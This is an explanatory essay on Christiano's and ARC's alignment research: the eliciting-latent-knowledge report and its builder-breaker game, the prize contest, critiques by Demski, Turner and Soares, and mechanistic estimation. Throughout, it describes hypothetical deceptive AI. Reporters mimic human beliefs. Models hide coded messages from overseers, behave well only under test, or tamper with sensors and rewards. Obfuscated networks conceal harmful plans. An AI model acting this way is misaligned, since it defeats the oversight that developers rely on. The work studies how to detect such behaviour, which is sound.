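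Christiano compares alignment research with early cryptography. Cryptographers used to test a scheme by telling a story about how someone might learn the secret, and only gradually developed exact definitions of what it means to learn nothing about it. He thinks theorists now leave this informal stage quickly, partly because they have lost interest in problems that are hard to formalise.

Wei Dai drew a more pessimistic lesson from the same history and asked why Christiano didn't, since cryptographers' systems have turned out to be insecure despite precise definitions and published proofs. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks that a proof doesn't cover, and that the people who build the systems ignore these attacks because they don't care enough about security. Although he is not a specialist, he expected that he could easily describe such attacks himself for almost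 any practical system with a security proof. He suggested SSH, a common program for logging in to remote computers, as a test, and guessed that experts already knew of an important gap between its proof and the real program.

If he is right, cryptography's failures came from low standards, and a field that took every hypothetical attack seriously could do much better. He conceded that he might become more pessimistic if someone showed him cases where careful analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways. He also doubted the comparison, because cryptographers face enemies who already exist, while alignment researchers mainly try to avoid creating one.

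Wei Dai also asked what else Christiano would want before anyone let such a system become superintelligent. Christiano said he would want proofs where possible, and demonstrations of how the system could fail if a key assumption were false. He would also want developers to search for inputs that make it misbehave, and to train versions under the worst conditions that the safety argument still allows. He expected this applied work to cost orders of magnitude more than the theory, even if the theorists found a very good algorithm.

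### The odds of success

Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that he and others can't come up with a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. The estimate doesn't directly measure the chance that the strategy would be safe in reality, and later testing might still uncover a fatal flaw. He thought the odds were high enough to make the search an exciting gamble.

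If the search fails, Christiano expects to learn which cases are hard, that is, which simple situations seem to make egregious misalignment inevitable. One commenter proposed such a case for every scheme that relies on helper models. These schemes need a first helper that is useful enough to assist with alignment but weak or simple enough for people to trust without any other helper, and perhaps no such model exists. Evolution went from the earliest mammals, which were harmless but could not have helped, to humans, who could help but are not safe, and it may not have produced any animal in between that was both safe and able to help. If developers can't find such a model, they have to trust their first useful helper without being able to check it.

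This would be a fundamental obstruction if someone could show it holds in general. So far it's only the outline of a failure story, because it doesn't explain why a helper capable enough to be useful would also be dangerous. A narrow helper that explains parts of another network might be very useful without being able to plan. But Christiano's own rule requires him to describe such a helper before he can dismiss the story.

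In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano also estimated how much this search affects the total risk from misalignment. He was far more optimistic than Yudkowsky about finding new alignment technology, and he said this optimism lowered his estimate of the risk by perhaps 25–50%. He called this their most interesting and important disagreement because it concerns the area in which they both work. Christiano also thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky did that developers could improvise without such a training method until early AI systems had completely changed the situation, and this difference accounted for more of the gap between their forecasts.

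## Builder and breaker in the report on eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021 Christiano published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a long worked example of his method, with Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Christiano had by then founded ARC, a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research. The three ask how developers could get a trained model to report what it knows. They present the search for an answer as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes how it might fail.

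### The diamond and the two reporters

The report's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves, and nobody can work out by hand how to operate them all. So the developers use the arrangement from Christiano's earlier failure story about human feedback. A model called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after a series of actions, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted video people would rate highest.

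The search may find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake, or tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a theft. The developers could add more sensors, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on that. A capable enough system might fool every sensor, and people would have to keep adding more to protect the diamond from their own security system.

The developers would rather use the information the predictor has. It predicted that the camera would show a diamond after the theft, so in some sense it must have had information about the tampering. They therefore give it a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

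The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask questions only about simple cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. But two very different reporters do equally well in the simple cases. Let z be the predictor's internal state, v the predicted video and a the actions:

direct translator: answer = T(z)

human simulator: answer = H(v, a)

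The direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. The developers train only on cases that a person can judge correctly, so both reporters give the same answers in training and have the same loss. When a plan fools a person into thinking the diamond is safe, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

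If the people who label the data ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistake. The human simulator is also only one of many bad reporters that fit the data. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that a reporter could reason in some other way, answer every training question correctly, and still fail on harder ones.

To make the example precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows between them, in which the probabilities for each variable depend only on its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it:

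P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A person's net might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator would search the points for the diamond and then choose the matching value in the person's net. Real networks are much messier, but the breaker only needs to describe one way a predictor could work.

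### The rules

A round starts when the builder proposes a training method. The breaker answers with a test case, a description of how the predictor and the people might think. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad one it might produce instead. The builder can then ask for more details and try to show that those details contradict each other or that training would find the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker must find another test case; otherwise, the builder needs a new method.

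A bad reporter counts against a proposed method only if it understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a good test case, but replacing its atoms with other carbon atoms over many years is not, because people could disagree about whether that is theft. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model knows, but they think they can do without one for now because every method they have tried fails in a case where nobody would dispute that the model knew.

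The breaker doesn't have to show that the test case is likely. The method must handle any case that is logically consistent and physically possible. This standard is closer to what a commenter on Christiano's earlier account had called ordinary paranoia than to what the commenter called worst case. Christiano had already argued that such a high standard makes research faster. He and his colleagues add that a method might work for AI at about the human level and fail soon afterwards, before anyone could replace it.

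Both players can leave out details that they could supply on request, as a mathematician does in an informal proof. The breaker first tries to defeat a whole family of methods at once. If that is difficult, the builder adds detail to make the method easier to attack.

### Better training data

The simplest method fails because the reporter can get a perfect score by copying an onlooker's judgment. The builder next proposes getting labels from someone who knows more than the onlooker. This person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels the result.

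Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An onlooker checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the onlooker gets this case wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough human onlooker, who checks as many of the hundred weaknesses as possible. This reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator. But a superhuman AI might attack the camera through some fact about transistors that no human knows, and the simulated human would miss this however carefully they looked.

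The next method therefore has to increase what people know. The builder gives them AI assistants that propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. Such assistants might come from iterated amplification or from debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Christiano and colleagues assume that these schemes work and that the assistants are honest.

The breaker answers that gradient descent may acquire knowledge with less computation than any process that people can follow. A future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take far less computation to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The method is not competitive if the assistants need much more computation than the predictor, but if the developers keep to a competitive amount, the predictor will have knowledge that the people lack.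 The builder could win by showing that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent learns with a similar amount of computation, but nobody has shown this.

In this round Christiano assumes that amplification can provide a large team of helpers that is both capable and aligned, which Yudkowsky had denied in 2018, but even then amplification doesn't solve the problem.

The builder then tries imitative generalization, which searches for the changes to people's Bayes net that would most improve their predictions. The breaker uses the failure story that Christiano had already found for this method, in which the best net may have no variables for diamonds or robbers.

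Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. People could watch the simulation run, and within a few years they might find the parts of the code that correspond to everyday objects. The right answer might even be obvious once someone saw it. But Christiano and colleagues want to be able to say how people would recognise it, for any model the breaker might propose. They call this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things a mind uses to describe the world.

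### Penalties on the reporter

After these failures the builder stops relying on data alone and looks at how the reporter works. The developers now train it to minimise

loss on the answers + penalty

Both reporters have the same loss on the answers, so the penalty decides between them.

A human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The simulator's complexity h depends only on the human model, but the dictionary's complexity d(n) may grow with the number n of variables in the predictor. For example, a dictionary that finds people among rigid bodies may be fairly short, but one that finds them among atoms or quantum fields could be far longer. Once d(n) > h, the penalty favours the simulator.

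Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes its results. The predictor may compute that a thief takes the diamond well before it has computed everything the camera will show. A direct translator can answer at that point, while a human simulator can answer only after the video has been predicted. The builder therefore penalises reporters for using results that the predictor computes late.

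To defeat this proposal, the breaker imagines a thief who first rigs the camera so that it always shows the diamond, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. After the camera is rigged, the predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though it can't yet compute whether the thief will take it. A reporter trained to answer early can therefore output "safe" immediately.

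A further idea starts from the fact that a dictionary works for only one language. A direct translator would produce nonsense if the developers attached it to a different predictor, but a human simulator works with any predictor whose videos it can read. So the builder adds a penalty of

log(number of predictors the reporter works with)

The breaker's reporter gets round this by memorising a description of the right predictor. It simulates a human when it finds that predictor and gives nonsense answers when it finds any other. This adds very little complexity if the predictor has a short description, as it might if it applied a few physical laws to a huge number of atoms.

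The breaker defeats every method in the report, but needs steadily more specialised test cases to do so. In these cases, the predictor must be enormous yet simple to describe, the human simulator must be able to reason with little computation, and it must sometimes be possible to predict people's beliefs before the truth can be predicted. Christiano and colleagues took this as progress and no longer felt sure that there was any fundamental difficulty. Christiano put the chance that the worst-case problem is solvable at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

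The report also describes what Christiano and his coauthors would do if they had to use a powerful AI with little preparation. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if any reporter warned of tampering. A method can therefore be useful in practice even if the breaker has found a counterexample to it.

### The prize contest

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training method. An entry could win without solving the problem if it survived all the known counterexamples, so that the breaker would need to suppose something new about the world to defeat it. ARC told entrants that the breaker would usually look for a model that does exactly what the loss rewards.

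In a first round, described in Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, 25 people sent 30 proposals, and eight of them received $70,000 between them. By the end of the contest ARC had received 197 proposals. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, which came to $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The families of proposals it describes cover about 90% of the entries, and these are some of the main ones:

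| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | The reporter treats that state as a random number and uses it to pick any story that fits the video |
| Reject reporters that would help to predict what people believe | The reporter contains a human simulator in scrambled form |
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | The reporter hides coded messages to the other AI in its answers |
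| Require similar answers whenever the predictor's state is similar | The predictor stores facts as sentences, and adding "not" reverses one |
| Compress the predictor's state until nobody can reconstruct the video from it | The compressor simulates a person and keeps only that person's conclusions |

The most common proposal among prizewinners was to make the reporter useful to another AI. The other AI might, for instance, have to guess the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, which should be easier if the answers are true. The simplest way for the reporter to cheat is to put a code into the wording of its answers. Some entrants prevented this by allowing only short answers and checking them for consistency.

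The breaker then needs questions whose answers nothing else constrains, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. By answering 100 independent yes-or-no questions of this kind, a reporter could send any of 2¹⁰⁰ messages. The builder can exclude questions about the Moon, but when people can't tell whether somebody has tampered with the camera, the reporter can use that question in its code too.

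One losing idea, especially relevant to the dispute with Yudkowsky, is to train a series of gradually stronger predictors, each with a reporter that differs only slightly from the one before. The first predictor would be simple enough for honest translation to be the easiest way to answer, and the small changes would then keep later reporters honest. ARC compares this idea with a common view among machine learning researchers. The idea also resembles Christiano's answer to the evolution analogy, that developers can use each system to help supervise a slightly more intelligent one.

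The breaker supposes that a predictor gradually moves from one way of predicting to a completely different one:

prediction = (1 − w) × old method + w × new method

The weight w can rise smoothly from zero. But as soon as it is above zero, an honest reporter needs a whole second dictionary for the new method, and adding a human simulator may be simpler. In the Game of Life, for example, where a grid of cells switch on and off by fixed rules, a program could predict the grid cell by cell, or it could track gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. There may be no obvious method halfway between the two.

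Real systems may not change in this way, but the possibility shows that steady improvement in a system's predictions is not enough for Christiano's gradual argument. The overseer also has to keep up with changes in how the system makes those predictions.

ARC was surprised by how many people submitted similar ideas, most of which it had already considered. The overlap may mean that the obvious ideas were running out, but the report had also given every entrant the same starting point.

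### Demski's attempt to join the two programs

Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI, won a prize for a proposal to test a reporter by altering the predictor's state. The developers would make the smallest change that causes the reporter to report that the diamond is gone, rerun the rest of the prediction, and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. The breaker's counterexample is a reporter that checks one part of the state for signs of such a change. If it finds any, it switches from simulating what a person would believe about the video to simulating what a person would say if the diamond were gone.

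Later in 2022, Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* described the game's players as partners who map the possible plans together. The builder tries not to miss a good plan, and the breaker tries not to accept a bad one. A helpful breaker looks for counterexamples that eliminate as many similar plans as possible. Small technical objections are a good sign, since they suggest the breaker couldn't find anything wrong with the basic idea.

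Demski thinks outsiders often mistake the breaker's objections for predictions. When alignment researchers worry that an AI trained by reward will seize control of the reward signal, he says, they mean only that the reward can't rule this out, not that they are sure it will happen. The reward can't rule it out because an AI that wants the reward itself and an AI that wants what the reward stands for can behave identically in training. The human simulator is another example of this problem.

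The game doesn't have to be about the worst case. If the builder claims only that a plan will probably work, the breaker has to find failures that are likely enough to matter. Suppose a plan needs at least one of n coins to land heads. The breaker points out that they could all land tails, which has probability

P(all tails) = 2⁻ⁿ

With ten coins the probability is about 0.1%, which may be too high if the plan protects everyone on Earth, but with a billion coins the builder can ignore it. The breaker can also argue that there are many similar unlikely failures, and that together they are too likely to dismiss.

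Demski uses the game to explain why researchers need deconfusion. People who play it with the whole alignment problem keep running into the same words, such as "optimization", "agent", "values" and "beliefs". Eventually the builder can't add detail to a plan, and the breaker can't attack it properly, because neither knows exactly what such a word means. Demski thinks researchers should then try to make that word precise. In his view, Christiano's side reaches clarity by improving partial solutions and MIRI's side by stating the problem clearly, and the game allows for both. He warns against taking this as a description of the actual Christiano or MIRI.

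This gives deconfusion a clearer purpose than it had in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, where Beth's institute chose its problems because anybody who could reach the Moon would find them easy. In Demski's version, researchers can point to a plan that cannot proceed until a particular word is clarified. Demski also loosens Wentworth's demand for "True Names", definitions that hold up under any amount of optimisation.

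His example is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions a person might take. The agent is then at most 100 times as likely as the person to take any given action, so if the person would very rarely cause a catastrophe, the agent will rarely cause one either. If it picks from a much smaller fraction, the guarantee becomes useless. The theory therefore fails under unlimited optimisation, but developers can use it to work out how much optimisation is too much.

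The synthesis leaves open how soon researchers should stop building proposals and start defining terms. MIRI could argue that by 2014 its researchers had run into the same words often enough to justify defining them. Christiano could reply that he was able to describe why his reporters were failing without defining "agent".

### Turner's objection

The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected in the comments that the game encourages people to keep assuming speculative dangers are real. He argued that each time they do, they rule out more simple methods, until they are considering only a small, strange set of plans that may have little to do with the actual problem. He counted hoping for worst-case guarantees among these plans.

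In Turner's example, developers first train a network to predict data and imitate people, and then reward it for approaching a diamond. The breaker says the network might come to value the reward instead of the diamond. Turner conjectured that such a network would already have a concept of diamonds but no detailed model of its own training. The first rewards would then strengthen the diamond concept, and the network might never come to value the reward.

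He accepted that this argument could be wrong. But in his experience, people who play the game conclude that simple reinforcement learning won't work, when they should ask under what conditions it would. They could find the concepts that influence an imitation-trained network's decisions and watch how further training changes them. Somebody who had to choose a plan tomorrow would have to count every present doubt against it, but researchers who still have time can do experiments to reduce the doubt.

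Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument, and that running an experiment is a legitimate move. In his view, players who treat every counterexample as fatal and never return to abandoned plans are playing badly. Turner agreed that he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it.

They still disagreed about how much experiments can show. Demski admitted to a bias against them, because he didn't see how anyone could be confident that results from today's systems would apply to highly capable ones. He compared this to judging the land beyond the next hill from the near side. He also suspected that a large enough network contains both the wanted and the unwanted motive from the start, so training would have to tell them apart. Turner answered that, by the same argument, every possible loss function would be unsafe, which he didn't think Demski believed. Demski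 expected developers to need loss functions that depend on what happens inside the network as well as on its outputs.

Turner's objection is strong against anyone who uses the game to decide which methods are worth testing experimentally. It is weaker against "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021), which says that the simplest training method might work in practice. But if the builder gets credit only for surviving the worst case, players have little reason to find out whether that method works.

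### MIRI and Soares's critique

Christiano and colleagues say that MIRI's researchers were interested in ontology identification long before they were, and deserve significant credit for it. They also recognise the human simulator in an earlier discussion by Yudkowsky, although he was more concerned with mistakes in the training data. They describe their research method as related to Yudkowsky's 2015 essay on foreseeable difficulties, but they are more willing to count strange and unlikely failures, and they don't claim that safe AI requires the method. This is better evidence of a link between the builder–breaker method and MIRI than the 2018 exchange, though they don't say that Yudkowsky's essay led to their method.

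They also list problems that they are not working on, including decision theory, counterfactuals, milder forms of optimisation and the meaning of "agency" and "corrigibility". Many of these problems were on MIRI's agenda. They expect some of them to come up again, but think researchers will make more progress once the problems arise in a concrete situation.

Soares criticised this and several other alignment plans in July 2022. He thought nearly all of them ignored what he calls the sharp left turn, the point when an AI's abilities suddenly start to work across many new areas but its alignment does not. He wrote much of the critique as conversations with imaginary versions of other researchers and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. For the 2021 report, he imagined a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt because Christiano had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand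 it.

Soares criticises a plan in which developers train a reporter alongside the AI, use it to notice when the AI starts to consider deception, and train the bad behaviour away. He objects that an AI might gain its most important abilities outside gradient descent, much as humans gained most of their technology through culture rather than genes. Further training might then be too slow to correct the AI.

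Soares also expects the AI's concepts to change too quickly for the reporter to keep up. He imagines someone who scans the brains of mammals throughout evolution and learns to read their visual cortex very well. The animals then become human, invent language and start thinking about topology, and the scans no longer reveal much. A reporter that could keep up would itself need to be very capable, and the developers would have to keep it honest through the same sudden change. He concluded that the plan depended on wholly unrealistic assumptions.

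Soares was more sympathetic to Wentworth, who hoped to find a common format for concepts that would apply even to an alien mind. Soares doubted this would succeed but thought it addressed the real problem. Christiano and colleagues consider ontology identification essentially the same as an earlier problem of Wentworth's, how to match the variables in an agent's model to things in the world. So Soares seems to have objected less to the question in the report than to the expectation that a reporter could follow the AI through a sudden change.

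Christiano replied that the sharp left turn was too vague to help him. He said researchers at ARC write down specific ways an AI's abilities might extend far beyond its training, such as long chains of logical deduction or continued learning by trial and error, and then ask whether a proposed method would still work. Some of these cases raise real problems, but he had found none that looked fatal. He wanted Soares to describe what the AI would be computing after the turn and why a reporter couldn't follow it.

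Wentworth objected that this way of working assumes somebody can state the problem concretely, when stating it may be the hardest part. Christiano answered that "concrete" didn't have to mean formal. He wanted examples of plans that fail because of the difficulty, and he didn't think the sharp left turn had any yet, since existing plans fail for simpler reasons. Wentworth also complained that the approach ignores unknown dangers. Christiano felt this complaint was like telling cryptographers not to bother with a known weakness because the real difficulty is that security is hard, though he admitted this wasn't a fair summary of Wentworth's view.

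Christiano is right that Soares gave the breaker's conclusion without a test case. But the breaker can only use failures that someone can describe, so the game would miss a danger that nobody understands well enough to describe. Soares thinks the most important danger is of this kind, and losing a round would not persuade him otherwise.

### Later use of the method

The game remained a way to learn how to think about alignment after the contest ended. One contestant later wrote that most of the report's value for them came from seeing the builder and breaker at work. An article of advice for researchers on the core problems of alignment linked to Demski's essay as late as November 2025.

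The AI agents that Chen and colleagues studied in 2026 worked in a similar loop, with benchmarks in place of the breaker. This is closer to what Turner wanted, and it let the agents test far more methods than people could have argued about on paper. But the study did not cover the 2021 report's problem of how to get a model to reveal what it knows.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continued to work on that problem through heuristic arguments. Its paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* addresses an open problem that ARC then called central to its approach.

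## How Christiano's program turned to explaining neural networks

The methods in the 2021 report were all attempts to train a reporter to reveal the predictor's latent knowledge. By late 2022 ARC had an idea that didn't require a reporter. Developers collect many cases in which nobody has touched the camera and the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond, then look for an explanation of why it makes that forecast. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether the same explanation applies to each new case. If a thief has rigged the camera, the forecast still shows a diamond, but for a different reason, and the developers can reject the plan.

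This avoids the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator, because nobody asks the network a question. But it requires an exact definition of an explanation. People can't write explanations for networks with billions of parameters, so a computer has to find them, and it needs a way to score them. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that with a formal definition and a way to check explanations, finding one becomes a search problem with an easily computed objective, as training a network is.

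### Heuristic arguments

A proof would be an explanation, but ARC doesn't think anyone can prove much about large networks. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for a weaker standard in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). Mathematicians often use heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that two facts are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Twin primes, such as 29 and 31, are a good example. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If the primality of n told us nothing about n + 2, the share of numbers that begin a pair of twin primes would be

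1 / (ln N)²

or one in 429 near a billion. Then somebody points out that a large prime n is odd, so n + 2 is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Somebody else adds that n is not a multiple of 3, so n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4. After similar corrections for 5, 7 and the other primes, the estimate is about one in 325.

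A correct proof stays correct whatever anyone adds, but each new heuristic argument can change the estimate. Christiano and his coauthors wanted an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π and returns an estimate:

G(X | π)

The estimator should change its estimate when an argument is good and ignore spurious arguments. In alignment, the quantity being estimated might be the probability that a network does something catastrophic. The paper lists conditions that such estimates should satisfy and describes a simple estimator that turns out to be inadequate, but leaves the main problem open. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), heuristic arguments are common in mathematics (Erdős and Ulam published one for Fermat's last theorem in 1971), but hardly anyone had tried to formalise the rules. When Xu discussed the paper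 with Filan in 2023, the hope was still that it would lead to a mathematical definition of an anomaly.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. He explained why in three posts, which ARC recommended to its readers.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president. Nothing in the network explains this further, so ARC has to accept it as a brute fact about the data. But if ARC also accepts "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, the explanation is useless for safety. Matolcsi didn't know how to distinguish the two cases. He also feared that a search for explanations would waste computation on ones the model doesn't use, for example by deriving Newton's theory of gravity to connect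 falling apples with the Moon's orbit when the model itself had never learned that connection.

Anomaly detection may raise a false alarm when the AI protects the diamond in a new way. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots for the diamond, which never happened in training, and the AI shoots them down with a swarm of its own. The diamond then stays in the vault for a completely new reason. The method may also miss an attack by a deceptive AI, which might attack its developers for the same reason it had always behaved well, that each was the best way to gain power at the time.

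Christiano answered the first worry in 2026. ARC had once been willing to treat some facts about computation, such as the value of a queen in chess, as brute facts. It now wants to explain everything that happens inside a computation and to accept brute facts only about data from the outside world, preferring the simplest ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so ARC should not end up accepting it when looking for simple facts. This position is much clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised. It is also more ambitious, because ARC can no longer excuse a failure by saying that the fact in question had no explanation.

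### The Matching Sampling Principle

Until 2025 ARC had no good way to tell whether an estimate was accurate enough. ARC's *Competing with sampling* provides a standard, which is to do at least as well as trying the network on random inputs. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is

Var / N

where Var is the variance of the network's output. The Matching Sampling Principle is the conjecture that for any kind of network there is a mechanistic estimator which, given a short explanation of the particular network, uses about as much computation as those N runs and has an error no larger than this. The explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC requires one explanation to serve for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

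ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator works out the answer from the structure of the computation, without assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. In a 2026 overview of ARC's research, Mike Winer, speaking only for himself, illustrates this with the Liouville function λ(i). It is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if the number is odd. Suppose we want its average over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). We compute it for 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and the values add up to 40.

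sampling: 40 / 1,000 = 0.04

mechanistic: 40 / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004

The sampling estimate treats the other billion numbers as if they resembled the 1,000 examined. The mechanistic estimate is based on the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing the value at one number doesn't help predict the value at another. Under that presumption, the unexamined numbers still contribute zero on average, so the 1,000 known values add only their own contribution to the estimate.

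If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, because a billion tosses add up to around 33,000 in either direction. A sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03, so the 40 was luck and the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times more accurate. But mathematicians have not proved the independence assumption. If it were badly wrong, the estimate could be very inaccurate, and ARC claims that somebody could then give the estimator an argument that corrects the estimate.

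In an extreme example from ARC, a network with n-bit inputs outputs 1 on all hundred inputs that somebody checks, while a simple analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. The mechanistic estimate of the average is 100/2ⁿ, which counts the hundred checked outputs as 1 and assumes the rest average 0. A sensible person would guess that the network always outputs 1, and ARC expects that if it does, a short explanation exists. Without that explanation, the estimator is not allowed to use the pattern.

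This way of reasoning makes sense for a model that may be deceiving its developers, though it would be perverse for most other purposes. Such a model behaves well in tests so that its developers will conclude it behaves well elsewhere. If it passes 10,000 tests but would attack in a situation that none of them covers, the sampling estimate of the danger is zero. The mechanistic estimate counts the tests only as 10,000 safe cases, and the danger in all other cases has to be worked out from the network's internals. Winer wants to apply the same rule to every component of the network and to break the calculation into simple pieces that can't work together to mislead the developers. This keeps good behaviour in tests from hiding the danger elsewhere, but the estimate for untested cases now depends entirely on the explanation of the network. If that explanation leaves out the part that recognises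 tests, the mechanistic estimate may also be close to zero.

Sampling also fails when disasters are rare. In an example from ARC, a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold together. Each has a probability of one in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Somebody who understands this can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples. Somebody who only counts catastrophes needs about 10¹⁸.

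### Random networks

ARC's best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each resulting number. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of such a network when its weights are random and its inputs follow a normal distribution. Christiano is one of the senior authors.

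Their algorithm never runs an input through the network. It starts with the means and covariances of the inputs, calculates what the first layer does to them, and continues layer by layer to the output. For more accuracy, it also tracks higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far a distribution is from normal. For a network with a fixed number of layers and n units in each, the time needed to reach a typical error of ε grows like

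sampling: n² / ε²

their algorithm: n / ε²

so the advantage grows with the width of the network. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires ε to be small enough. In experiments with networks 256 units wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight hidden layers they fell behind sampling at the highest order that Wu and colleagues tried. These figures count arithmetic operations. The current code also spends most of its running time on small extra steps that barely affect the count.

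The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a relative error of under 30%. That many samples would usually not include the event at all. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes an earlier project in which methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling in language models too. But those methods did not beat a direct search for inputs that cause the rare output.

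ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes similar results for other random problems, including random logical formulas and the permanents of random matrices. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

This is progress on a problem where many people would have expected sampling to do better. But a random network hasn't learned anything, so it has no plans that an estimator could miss.

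### Trained networks, real data and anomalies

Wu and colleagues' algorithm has good guarantees only before training begins. When they used it to train a tiny network to imitate a random one, it did slightly worse than ordinary gradient descent, possibly because training had made the weights less random. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but no full solution, on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano tells a commenter that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard. He would count it as a huge milestone to explain AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks, one of which has 432 parameters.

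Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify structure and pass it to an estimator. He says that continued failure here would be "a huge red flag".

Real data pose a separate difficulty, because nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts about the inputs from samples, on the grounds that training has optimised the network to look good but nothing has optimised the inputs to mislead. In the simplest case, developers estimate the mean of the inputs from samples and then calculate the network's average output mechanistically. ARC had spent very little time on harder cases.

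Anomaly detection, the original reason for wanting explanations, has made the least progress. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture and that he can't say how it would work. ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside until it can explain why a model does well.

### Obfuscated code

ARC has a counterexample from cryptography to the plan of explaining a network only after it is trained. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which means scrambling a program so that it still runs but nobody can efficiently recover how it works. Formally, it guarantees only that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that do the same thing. A neural network is a program, so somebody could in principle scramble one that contains a harmful plan. An analyst who had only the finished weights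 could then learn little more than by running the network.

Nobody has shown that gradient descent produces networks like this. Researchers might ordinarily note the possibility and carry on, but Christiano wants methods that work even in the worst case. By that standard, the possibility alone is enough to rule out every method that looks only at finished weights, including any that people might use to read a network's goals.

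ARC's answer is to build the explanation while the network trains. A second program would add to the explanation whenever gradient descent adds something to the network. Anyone who scrambles a program has the original at some point, so a complete record of the scrambling contains information that is hidden in the scrambled program. Suppose the model learns that a certain chemical makes refrigerators work better and destroys the ozone layer. Winer hopes the explanation would incorporate this fact at the same time, so that an estimate of the harm from the model's plans would account for it. Amplification had failed because the overseer could not keep up with what gradient descent learned, but in this proposal the overseer would learn it from the same process.

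The proposal rules out the simplest version of the counterexample, but nobody has a general method for turning a record of training into an explanation. The proposal also wouldn't help with a network whose developers kept no such record.

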